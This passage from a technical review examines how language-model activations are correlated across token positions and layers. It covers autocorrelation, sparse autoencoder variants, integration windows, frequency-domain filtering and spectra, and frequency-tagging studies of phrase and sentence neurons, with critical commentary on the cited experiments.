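Autocorrelation also makes measured correlations between units less reliable. For two unrelated units that both have $r = 0.9$, the formula applies with $r^2 = 0.81$ in place of $r$, which gives the equivalent of about 27 independent observations. Their measured correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.19. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be about one and a half standard deviations from zero, compared with nearly five if all 256 tokens were independent.

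The formula fails when the correlation levels off above zero. This happens in deep layers, where all the vectors of a text share a component. If a unit's correlation never falls below 0.05, the variance of its average can't fall below $0.05\sigma^2$, so a text counts as at most 20 independent observations, however long it is. Using more texts helps, and so does subtracting each text's mean when the analysis doesn't depend on that mean.

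### What the correlations consist of

If all token vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, the input autocorrelation $c_0(\tau)$ would measure how much more often the same token occurs at two positions $\tau$ tokens apart than its frequency predicts. Cagnetta and Acevedo extend this idea to deeper layers, where the correlation should reflect how often two positions encode the same hidden variable, such as a topic. More abstract variables govern longer stretches of text, so layers that encode them should have longer correlations.

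The first test of this used artificial data with known hidden variables. The generator, the Random Hierarchy Model, starts from one symbol and replaces it with a pair. It then replaces each symbol in the pair with another pair, and so on through five levels, until it has 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol has eight possible replacements. No two symbols share a replacement, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from the tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, and symbols at the next three levels up govern four, eight and sixteen.

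Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences until its predictions were almost as good as the rules allow. They then used regression to split each activation vector into contributions from the 63 symbols in the tree. Layer 1 mostly encoded the current token at odd positions and, at even positions, the symbol above the pair of tokens just completed. In layer 2, the symbol above the last four tokens accounted for 98–99% of the variance at positions 4, 12, 20 and 28.

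These encodings should make the autocorrelation fall in steps as the lag grows. For example, the symbol above tokens 17 to 24 is certain only from position 24, and it helps to predict tokens until the end of the sentence. If a layer holds it from position 24 to position 31, the last one the model reads, it contributes to the correlation with position 31 at lags up to 7. By the same reasoning, the symbol above tokens 25 to 28 contributes at lags up to 3, and the one above tokens 29 and 30 only at lag 1. The measured correlation in layer 3 had these steps, falling by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and 24 between lags 7 and 8. Symbols that the model encoded at both positions accounted for 52–95% of the correlation in layers 3 and 4 at lags up to 7.

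The steps appeared one at a time during training. The model's loss (its prediction error) fell in stages as it learned larger groups of tokens. When it had learned groups of four, only lag 1 stood out in layer 4. The plateau at lags 1 to 3 appeared after it learned groups of eight, and the one at lags 4 to 7 after it learned groups of sixteen. Each plateau came one stage after the model had learned the symbol responsible for it. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the model starts carrying a symbol forward when it begins to learn the larger group that the symbol helps to identify.

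These results come from one set of rules and one training run. Even in this simple case, correlations did not keep growing through the last layer. Layer 5 mostly encoded upcoming tokens, and its peak correlation was a tenth of layer 3's.

The hidden variables in real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins. They studied five pretrained models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared the integrated autocorrelation with the mean persistence of the 1,000 most active features. A feature's persistence is the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. Both measures tended to rise with depth, and their correlation across layers ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the model and the texts. Subtracting the text mean strengthened the correlation in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

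These coefficients are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, much as neighbouring tokens do, so the 26 layers provide far fewer than 26 independent observations.

Removing features is a more direct test. The researchers took long runs in which a persistent feature stayed active, deleted that feature's direction from every vector except the last, and measured how much the correlation with the last vector changed. As a control, they deleted a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist. The table gives results for The Pile, a large collection of English text.

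| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Control feature | One persistent feature, compared with the token after the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −7.5% | −58.8% | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −6.2% | −53.0% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.4% | −5.6% | −68.1% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −20.3% | −65.8% | −0.2% | −4.2% |
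| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −18.0% | −43.7% | −0.7% | −8.4% |

The control is not quite fair, because in Gemma 2 9B a persistent feature typically made up 1.2% of a vector's squared length at the positions where both features were active, and the control feature only 0.29%. Still, this fourfold difference is too small to explain why removing the persistent feature lowered the correlation by 3% while removing the control feature barely changed it. The last column raises a different doubt, because in Pythia removing the persistent feature substantially lowered the correlation even with a token where that feature was no longer active. The feature's direction was apparently still present at that token, but too weakly for the autoencoder to count the feature as active.

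The experiment also edited recorded vectors without rerunning the model, so it shows what the correlation is made of but not whether later computation depends on it.

### Correlations that change along the text

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured correlations from one reference position, but *Priors in Time* found that both the correlations and the number of dimensions change along a text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured the correlations by computing the cosine similarity between vectors at evenly spaced positions and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier.

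They estimated the effective number of dimensions at each position by comparing texts. If $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are unit-length vectors from the same position in two different texts, the estimate is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t\cdot x'_t)^2\big]}$$

The dimension estimate is exactly $k$ for vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It rises with position, so an autoencoder that allows the same number of features at every token can reconstruct activations more easily at position 5 than at position 500.

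The researchers also measured how much of each vector repeats earlier ones by projecting it onto the space spanned by its predecessors. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. The projection uses the vector itself to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so this result doesn't mean that 80% of the next vector could be forecast. Some overlap is also inevitable. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, like that of Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random directions would capture about 12% of a random vector's variance, and more if activations occupy only part of the space.

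### Separating context from new information

This overlap motivated Temporal Feature Analysis, which *Priors in Time* proposes as an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders. It splits each activation into a part that comes from the context and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

Both parts use the same dictionary $D$ of feature directions. A small attention layer computes $z_{p,t}$ by combining encoded versions of the earlier vectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, $x_t - D z_{p,t}$, as $z_{n,t}$. Training minimises the total reconstruction error and requires only the new part to be sparse, so features in the context part can stay active for as long as the text warrants. The paper calls the context part predictable, but the current vector serves as the attention query and so partly determines which earlier material is combined.

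The researchers trained this system and ordinary autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The system reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoder, with each explaining 79% of the variance on web text. The context part supplied 74–81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, so most of what it contributes varies little.

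The benefit is that the context part mostly captures slow changes in the activations, whereas ordinary autoencoders mostly capture fast ones. The researchers split the activations into slow and fast components of equal energy and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The context part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the context codes were much more alike for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. The ordinary codes showed little similarity between tokens in either case.

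Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. In the context part, the similarity between the subject and verb codes was almost the same for these sentences as for unambiguous versions, whereas in ordinary autoencoders it differed sharply. The researchers argue that a good code should be stable here because a model reading "man" can't yet rule out either interpretation.

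The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the model read a 500-token random walk over a grid of nine words, from which it could learn which words were neighbours. The researchers then replaced the representation of the current word with that of another word on the grid. When they used the context part, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words, but essentially none of the replacements worked with ordinary autoencoder codes.

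The method has several drawbacks. Encoding a token requires the vectors of the tokens before it, whereas an ordinary autoencoder needs only the token's own vector. The context part uses many features at once, so it is harder to interpret feature by feature, although the new part still has features with recognisable meanings. The two parts also compete during training. In Llama, the new part often dominated and made the context part useless until the researchers changed the sparsity rule. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the context part never became dominant. Apart from the grid experiment, the evidence is mostly about similarity, and the researchers list tests during text generation as future work.

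In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik propose a simpler arrangement in which each feature adds its activation at the current token to a running state. Each feature has its own learned persistence coefficient between 0 and 1. A feature with a low coefficient follows the current token, while one with a high coefficient accumulates over many tokens. Training raises the coefficient when carrying a feature forward helps to reconstruct later activations, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which features are slow.

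### Correlation in the text or memory in the model

A network that processed each word in isolation would still produce correlated activations over a recipe that repeatedly mentions butter, flour and sugar, because related words tend to have similar vectors. In a trained transformer, the same correlation could come from the words themselves, from information that attention brings forward, or from both. Comparing the series with a shuffled version doesn't separate these sources, because a recipe has more order than a shuffled recipe whether or not the model carries information forward.

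Giving the model the same words after two different contexts separates the effect of earlier text from that of current input. Once the texts coincide, the inputs are identical, so any remaining difference in a unit's activation must come from the earlier text. If the difference disappears immediately, the unit responds only to current input, even if its activations are strongly correlated across positions.

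Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, tested an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network, with a design from brain research in which two groups of people followed the same stretch of a story after different beginnings. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by "and". They kept the second half and replaced the first with each of 30 random passages from the novel in turn. For each of the 650 units in the upper layer, they measured the absolute difference in activation between the original and altered versions at each shared word. A unit's timescale was the number of words it took for this difference to fall by half.

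About 70% of the 635 units that could be fitted had timescales below three words, and only about 13% had timescales above seven. One unit that earlier work had linked to syntax had a long timescale, at about seven words. Timescales estimated from Wikipedia text had a correlation of 0.82 with the original estimates. When a full stop replaced the comma and "and", most timescales dropped to nearly zero, so the network largely discarded its context at the end of a sentence.

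Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the context instead of replacing it, and most units kept similar timescales. They concluded that these units depend mainly on which words occurred, not on their order. But a timescale measures how fast a difference fades, not its size, so this result alone doesn't establish their conclusion. They had better evidence that some slow units matter to the model. Switching off ten slow units, which they called integrators, impaired its predictions only for the last words of sentences, where the most context has built up.

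A transformer can look up earlier tokens in its key-value cache, so the difference in a unit's activation may fall to zero and reappear 50 tokens later. Timescales in transformers therefore describe the average influence of earlier tokens at each distance, not the decay of a stored trace.

### Integration windows in transformers

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows to structure-yoked...*, measured this average influence by swapping one word at a time. They ran 600-word passages through GPT-2-small, replaced a single word with one of the five likeliest alternatives, and recorded how much each unit changed at every later position. Averaging over swaps gives the unit's integration window:

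$$\theta(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|a_{k+\Delta} - a^{*}_{k+\Delta}\big|$$

Here $k$ is the position of the swapped word, $\Delta$ is the distance from it, and $a$ and $a^*$ are the activations before and after the swap. After dividing by the value at $\Delta = 0$, they found that a mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted best in every layer:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{norm}}(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

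The exponential part describes the influence of nearby words. Its median rate $b$ fell from 4.4 in layer 2, where the influence almost disappears after one word, to 0.7 in layer 6, where it halves with each word. For distant words, the influence follows the power law, whose median share $c$ rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11 and whose median exponent $a$ fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. A word 100 positions back has about 2.6% of its immediate effect with the late-layer values, compared with about 0.1% with the early-layer values.

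The power law need not describe any single text. A pronoun may depend heavily on a name 200 words earlier while the words around it don't depend on that name. Averaging many such cases with different distances can give a smooth, slowly falling curve.

An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows apart from a peak at distance zero, much like the flat autocorrelation Cagnetta and Acevedo found before training. In trained models, both windows and autocorrelations lengthen with depth. In physical systems at equilibrium, a theorem links correlations with responses to small disturbances. A transformer is not such a system, and Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also pass on disturbances over longer distances.

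Swaps can also show whether a window stops at a boundary. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences without punctuation or capitals. In late layers, a swapped word had less influence across a sentence boundary than at the same distance within a sentence. Their measure of this extra drop rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The drop was no larger at paragraph boundaries than at sentence boundaries.

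In *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) measured predictions instead of activations and reached a different conclusion. They kept the last 1 to 20 words of a 100-word passage and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. The resulting change in the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank as a power law in the number of words kept, with an extra sharp drop once the kept words covered the whole current sentence. This extra drop almost vanished when they deleted the punctuation mark before the sentence.

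Skrill and Norman-Haignere found a boundary effect without punctuation, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Their sentences came from unrelated texts, so an abrupt change of subject marked each boundary. The effect was smaller in continuous paragraphs. A boundary may also alter many activations without much effect on the next word.

When Liu and Ding gave a similar task to 100 Chinese readers, they found a weaker boundary effect, and the sharp drop came one word before the readers could see the whole sentence. People may infer where a sentence began without seeing the mark. *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, 2025) reports that the brain integrates sound over fixed stretches of time, regardless of the length of speech units such as words. A transformer's early layers are the nearest parallel, since their windows depend on the number of words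 and only a little on sentence boundaries.

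## Frequency analysis over token positions

Frequency analysis expresses the autocorrelation function in another form. For a stationary series, the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so a unit whose activation stays correlated over many tokens has most of its power at low frequencies. Rhythms are easier to see in the spectrum because they appear as peaks. The analyst can also filter a series to remove its slow or fast changes. Researchers have used frequency analysis to compare layers, to separate information about words from information about documents, and to look for neurons that track phrases and sentences.

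### Transforms, power and the 0.5 limit

The discrete Fourier transform, also used in phase randomisation, gives a coefficient $X_k$ for each wave that completes $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ cycles over a series of $T$ values. Wave $k$ has a frequency of $k/T$ cycles per token, and the values $P_k = |X_k|^2/T$ form the power spectrum. The highest frequency a series can show is 0.5 cycles per token, because the fastest possible pattern alternates between two values and completes one cycle every two tokens. A faster wave has the same values at every token as some slower one. For example, a wave with 0.75 cycles per token can't be distinguished from one with 0.25.

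Suppose a unit is active only on the first word of every four-word sentence, and each word is one token. Over two sentences its series is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The transform gives $X_k = 1 + e^{-i\pi k}$, which is 2 for even $k$ and 0 for odd $k$. Apart from the average at $k = 0$, the spectrum has equally high peaks at 0.25 cycles per token ($k = 2$) and 0.5 cycles per token ($k = 4$). The first peak matches the four-token period of the unit's activity, and the second is a harmonic. Harmonics appear at multiples of the basic frequency whenever a repeating pattern isn't a sine wave.

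Many studies of language models use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead, which yields only real numbers:

$$f_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_t \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{T}\left(t+\tfrac12\right)k\right]$$

In the DCT, wave $k$ completes only $k/2$ cycles, so its frequency is $k/(2T)$. In the Fourier transform, a jump between the values at the two ends of the text adds power at high frequencies. The DCT avoids this by continuing the series with its mirror image. *FAEDKV* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mirroring contributes to the strong emphasis on low frequencies in studies that use the DCT.

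As with autocorrelation, the analyst should first subtract the mean of the series and remove the first-token spike. The mean appears as power at frequency zero, which would inflate the share of low-frequency power, and the spike adds the same power at every frequency. The spectrum of a single text is also very noisy. For random noise, the standard deviation of the estimate at each frequency is as large as the true value, and a longer text adds more frequencies without making the estimate at each one more precise. Averaging the spectra of 100 independent texts reduces the standard deviation to about 10% of the true value.

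Low-frequency power alone is not evidence of a rhythm. If a unit's correlation shrinks by a factor $r$ with each token, its spectrum is proportional to

$$\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2-2r\cos(2\pi f)}$$

This curve falls smoothly from its peak at zero frequency. For $r = 0.9$, the lowest tenth of the frequency range contains about 80% of the power and the lowest fifth about 90%. A claim that a model's activations are periodic needs a peak that stands out from such a curve.

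### Filters that bring in later tokens

An analyst filters a series by transforming it, setting the unwanted coefficients to zero and transforming it back. A low-pass filter keeps the slow changes, a high-pass filter keeps the fast ones, and a band-pass filter keeps a range in between. Each coefficient is a sum over all positions, so each filtered value depends on the whole text, including later tokens.

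The simplest low-pass filter keeps only $k = 0$, which replaces the vector at every position with the average over the text. In "The keys were in the drawer.", the filtered vector at the second "the" would contain a seventh of the vector at "drawer". A classifier trained to predict the next word from this filtered vector could succeed by using the information from "drawer" itself. This leak from later tokens invalidates any prediction test on a left-to-right model. It matters less for models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions, because their activations already depend on later tokens.

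An analyst of a left-to-right model can use a filter that uses only the current and earlier positions, such as the running average $y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + (1-a)\,x_t$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. The filtered series $y_t$ lags behind the original series $x_t$. The analyst can also filter the activations up to each position separately and keep only the last value each time.

Information from later tokens may have affected a test in *FAEDKV*, a method for shrinking the key-value cache. Li and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia texts and transformed one layer's keys and values over the whole of each text. They then deleted one band of frequencies, transformed back and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Deleting low frequencies often did the most damage, but deleting some high-frequency bands also did significant damage. Because the transform covered the whole text, the altered keys and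 values at early positions contained traces of later tokens. Those traces may have helped the model predict the text, so the measured damage may not show the effect of losing the band alone. In practice, the method transforms only the keys and values of tokens the model has already read, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Spectra that shift with depth

He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fourier Transformer*, computed the spectrum of the hidden states entering different layers of RoBERTa-base and averaged it over all units and a set of Wikipedia articles. The spectrum of the word embeddings was nearly flat, with a few spikes at low frequencies. In deeper layers, power moved towards low frequencies and the spikes smoothed out, leaving a long tail at high frequencies. They concluded that neighbouring activations become more alike with depth, and used this redundancy to shorten the sequence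 between layers. BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, still performed comparatively well when the method removed up to 70% of its frequency components.

Newer work finds the same shift in left-to-right models, although it measures keys and values instead of the residual stream. In *FreqKV*, Kai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 news articles through LLaMA-2-7B. Energy was not strongly concentrated at low frequencies in the first layer, but gradually became so in later layers. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the lowest 20% of the spectrum contains the vast majority of the energy in Mistral v0.3-7B and Llama 3-8B, for both question answering and conversation summarisation.

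These spectra agree with Cagnetta and Acevedo's autocorrelations, which also lengthen with depth. They don't add evidence of a slow process in the model, because a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring positions already puts 90% of the power in the lowest fifth of the frequencies. The share is higher still if the average over the text isn't subtracted. The spectrum of the keys also depends on when they are recorded. Many models rotate each key by an angle proportional to its position, so a key that was constant along the text would oscillate after the rotation. Kai and colleagues compress keys before this step.

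They also tried to establish what the low and high frequencies represent. They replaced 1% of the words in 100 articles with synonyms and compared keys and values before and after. The lower half of the spectrum changed little, while the upper half was more sensitive. In a second experiment, LLaMA-2-7B-chat summarised long texts using only one half of the spectrum:

| Summarisation task | Score with low frequencies | Score with high frequencies |
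| --- | --- | --- |
| GovReport | 25.51 | 14.21 |
| QMSum | 21.81 | 16.54 |
| MultiNews | 26.9 | 15.55 |

Kai and colleagues interpret low frequencies as global meaning and high frequencies as local detail. Both results may have a simpler explanation. Changing one word alters the series mainly at one position, and a pulse at a single position has equal energy at all frequencies. The change is therefore larger relative to the upper half of the frequencies, which has less energy to begin with. Because the lower half has more energy, keeping it also preserves more of the original vectors than keeping the upper half does. A better control would remove the same amount of energy from each half.

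After brief further training, models can work with much of the high-frequency part of the older text removed. Kai and colleagues' method keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones intact and repeatedly halves the rest. After training on texts of 8,192 tokens, LLaMA-2-7B reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 7.04 on books at that length, compared with 6.98 for a fully trained model with an uncompressed cache. The result applies only to older tokens, because the local detail around the current word remained available.

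One way to separate the model's contribution from the text's is to examine the model's filters. This is possible in some state-space models, which process text by convolution, adding up earlier values with fixed weights. The Fourier transform of those weights shows which frequencies a layer passes on, whatever the text. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed the 12 layers of CodeSSM, a model that reads computer programs in both directions. They classified each filter by its average frequency (low-pass below about 0.16 cycles per token, high-pass above about 0.33) and by how its energy was divided between low and high frequencies. After training on a task that requires inferring variable types, the forward filter of layer 1 became high-pass and that of layer 4 became band-pass. The model also lost some of its information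 about program structure. This analysis can't be applied to an ordinary transformer, because attention has no fixed weights of this kind.

A transformer can also link distant tokens more closely than neighbouring ones, which makes the order of the text a questionable basis for defining smoothness. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, define it by attention instead. For each layer they average the attention between every pair of tokens, in both directions and over all heads, to get a matrix of link strengths $W$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the eigenvectors of $L = D - W$ take the place of waves. For a single unit with values $x$,

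$$x^{\mathsf T} L x = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

so a low-frequency component varies little between tokens that attend strongly to each other.

Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B ten kinds of number series, from constant through periodic to chaotic. The simpler series produced smoother activations, with less energy at high graph frequencies, and the differences became clearer as the context grew to 500 tokens. The measures also differed between series that the model continued about equally well. This is partly expected, because a constant series repeats the same number token and should give similar activations under almost any definition of smoothness. Graph frequencies are also not in cycles per token, so they aren't directly comparable with the layer spectra above.

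### Separating words, sentences and documents

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, asked whether filtering could separate kinds of linguistic information that change at different rates. They filtered each unit of BERT's 768-unit output vectors along the text, keeping one of five frequency bands. They then trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict three kinds of label from the filtered vector at each token: the word's part of speech, the document's topic, and the dialogue act, which is the function of an utterance in a conversation, such as an apology.

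The high band was the best filter for parts of speech, but the unfiltered vectors did better. The middle band was best for dialogue acts and about as good as no filter. The lowest band was best for topics and substantially better than no filter.

The published periods of these bands are too short by roughly a factor of four. Tamkin and colleagues give DCT index 8 a period of 32 tokens in a text of 512. By their formula, this wave completes four cycles over the text, so its period is 128 tokens. They also give their highest band periods of one to two tokens, but the limit of 0.5 cycles per token rules out periods shorter than two tokens.

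| Band | DCT indices | Published period, in tokens | Period by the formula, in tokens | Task it suits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | None of the three |
| Middle | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Dialogue act |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | None of the three |
| Low | 0–1 | 256 and above | 1,024 and above | Topic |

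The accuracies don't depend on these labels, but the linguistic interpretation does. The band described as sentence-length covers stretches that often contain several sentences.

The topic result is also weaker evidence about BERT than it might seem, because all tokens in a document have the same topic label. The lowest band keeps the document's average and half a cycle of slow change, so it gives the probe nearly the same summary of the whole document at every token. A probe with that summary should beat one that sees a single token's vector, even if no single vector represents the topic well. Applying the same filter to word vectors from before the first layer would show how much of the gain comes from averaging over words.

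Tamkin and colleagues then built the filters into the model. Their prism layer divides BERT's output units into five groups and restricts each group to one frequency band. After further training to fill in masked words, topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0% and dialogue-act accuracy from 47.1% to 54.0%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. The new model was also better at filling a gap of 100 masked tokens. The masked words were absent from the input, so leakage doesn't explain this improvement. In a left-to-right model, the same layer would leak information to each position about the words it has to predict.

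*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) reproduced the part-of-speech and topic results and replaced the five fixed bands with a learned filter. The filter gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights are trained together with the classifier. For topics, the learned filter reached 72.1%, compared with 71.2% for the lowest fixed band and 41.3% without a filter. For parts of speech it reached 95.9%, only 0.1 points better than no filter but 5.2 points better than the best fixed band. The part-of-speech filter gave higher weights to high frequencies but also kept many lower ones. A single high-frequency band therefore misses information that helps to identify a word's part of speech, perhaps from the rest of the sentence.

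Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then used a multilingual version of BERT on seven tasks in English, German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Filtering barely changed accuracy on tasks with a separate label for each word, such as recognising names (88.0% to 88.1%). It helped more on tasks with one label for a whole sequence, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (44.1% to 56.3%). The learned filters for different languages overlapped by 94–98%. They see this as a sign that frequency profiles characterise tasks independently of language. The labels probably contribute to the overlap too, since a label that stays the same throughout a sequence favours low frequencies in every language.

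### A hallucination detector whose time axis is depth

HSAD, a system for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), also uses frequency analysis. Its signal comes from a single token, usually the last one of the answer. This makes it unlike a lie detector that follows brain signals over time, to which *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares it.

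At that token, HSAD records four vectors in each layer: the attention output, the residual stream after attention, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The published formula sets the number of samples to four times the number of layers, so in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each unit gets a series of 128 values. HSAD applies a Fourier transform to each unit's series and keeps the largest amplitude, excluding the zero-frequency term (the average). A small neural network then classifies the answer from these amplitudes. Because the series runs through the layers at a single token, its frequencies measure variation across depth, not cycles per token.

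The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one (50% is chance). The baseline is the best of ten other methods in each case.

| Questions | HSAD, Qwen 2.5 7B | Best baseline | HSAD, Llama 3.1 8B | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 82.5 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | 92.1 | 73.4 | 86.7 | 80.2 |
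| SciQ | 94.7 | 76.6 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| NQ Open | 88.3 | 65.7 | 80.7 | 62.7 |

The comparison favours HSAD, however. Li and colleagues trained its classifier on 70% of the question–answer pairs, which they labelled by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Most of the ten baselines use no such labels and rely instead on the model's uncertainty, on agreement between several answers or on asking the model to judge itself. Li and colleagues did not test the same classifier on an ordinary activation vector from the same token. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, with about 245 left for testing, so HSAD's lead of 1.2 points for Qwen could be due to chance.

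It is also unclear whether the frequencies contribute anything. The series alternates between the residual stream and the updates that each layer adds to it. If the updates were negligible and a unit's residual value kept the same sign at all depths, every second sample would be close to zero. The largest amplitude would then always be at the fastest frequency, and it would equal the sum of the unit's residual values over the layers. Real updates aren't negligible, so HSAD's features may contain more than this sum, but a plain average over layers could capture much of the same information.

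Li and colleagues replaced the transform with each unit's maximum value, and detection got worse. A stricter control would be to average over layers, or to shuffle the layers before applying the same transform. Li and colleagues also report that switching off units with large amplitudes changed the model's answers, in some cases from Chinese to English. By the argument above, these units probably have very large activations, and removing them could disrupt a model whatever their frequencies.

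### Tagging phrases and sentences with a frequency

Tamkin's filters and HSAD use frequencies to extract information, whereas frequency tagging, a method taken directly from brain research, looks for a rhythm. In a 2016 experiment by Ding and colleagues, people listened to one-syllable words at a constant rate of four per second. Every two words formed a phrase and every four a sentence, as in "fat rat sensed fear", so words arrived at 4 Hz, phrases at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. The listeners' brain signals had peaks at all three frequencies. The sound repeated only at the word rate, so Ding and colleagues took the peaks at 1 and 2 Hz as evidence that the brain builds phrases and sentences.

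An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, adapted this design to language models. They studied six: GPT-2 (a version trained on Chinese), Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. The procedure for finding sentence and phrase neurons has these steps:

1. Join the four-word English sentences, or four-syllable Chinese ones, into a continuous text and record every MLP neuron.
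2. Average over tokens so that each English word or Chinese syllable has one value.
3. Declare that the values arrive at 4 Hz. The sentence rate is then 1 Hz and the phrase rate 2 Hz.
4. Take the Fourier transform of each neuron's series, then shuffle the series 1,000 times and transform it again. A neuron passes if its value at 1 Hz or 2 Hz lies outside the range that contains 95% of the shuffled results.
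5. Repeat the recording with the words of each sentence in random order. Convert the amplitudes to z-scores and compute how much each neuron's score differs between the two texts.
6. Select the neurons that passed step 4 and whose difference is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Those selected at 1 Hz are sentence neurons, those selected at 2 Hz are phrase neurons, and some are both.

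All six models had neurons of each kind. On the Chinese sentences, most of these neurons were in late layers in Llama and GLM-4, middle layers in GPT-2 and early layers in Gemma. The highest share in any layer was lower in the newer version of each model: 4.5% for Llama 3.1 against 11% for Llama 2, and 22% for Gemma 2 against 27% for the original Gemma. An and colleagues suggest that the newer versions may use fewer neurons for syntax to support more advanced abilities.

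An and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers. Each person heard 40 trials of nine four-syllable sentences, with one syllable every 250 milliseconds. The researchers measured how consistently the signal's phase at each frequency repeated from trial to trial. Phrase-rate responses became less common and sentence-rate responses more common from the primary auditory cortex towards the frontal language area. Across brain regions, the number of electrode sites that responded at the phrase rate was uncorrelated with the number that responded at the sentence rate. In the models, the numbers of phrase and sentence neurons were strongly correlated across layers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. An and colleagues conclude that brains process phrases and sentences in separate regions, whereas models combine them in the same layers.

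### What the peaks measure

The transform is simple enough here to write out. Let $w_1, \dots, w_4$ be a neuron's average activation on the first to fourth words of a sentence. For a text of $n$ sentences,

$$X_{1\,\mathrm{Hz}} = n\big[(w_1 - w_3) - i\,(w_2 - w_4)\big]$$

$$X_{2\,\mathrm{Hz}} = n\big[(w_1 + w_3) - (w_2 + w_4)\big]$$

These formulas do not use the assigned word rate of 4 Hz. With one value per word, the phrase rate of 2 Hz is 0.5 cycles per word, the highest frequency that can be resolved. The coefficient at that frequency compares the odd-numbered words with the even-numbered ones. A neuron can have a large phrase-rate coefficient because it tracks phrases, or because it responds to some other property that tends to differ between odd and even words.

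| What the neuron responds to | Activation on the four words | Peak at 1 Hz | Peak at 2 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first word of each phrase | 1, 0, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| Nouns, in "fat rat sensed fear" | 0, 1, 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| Verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The first word of the sentence | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Both words of the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

The table shows that a noun detector looks like a phrase neuron, while a neuron active throughout the first phrase looks like a sentence neuron. Any neuron that picks out one of the four positions has both peaks, because the second is a harmonic of the first. This alone could make the numbers of sentence and phrase neurons rise and fall together across layers, so the correlations are weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

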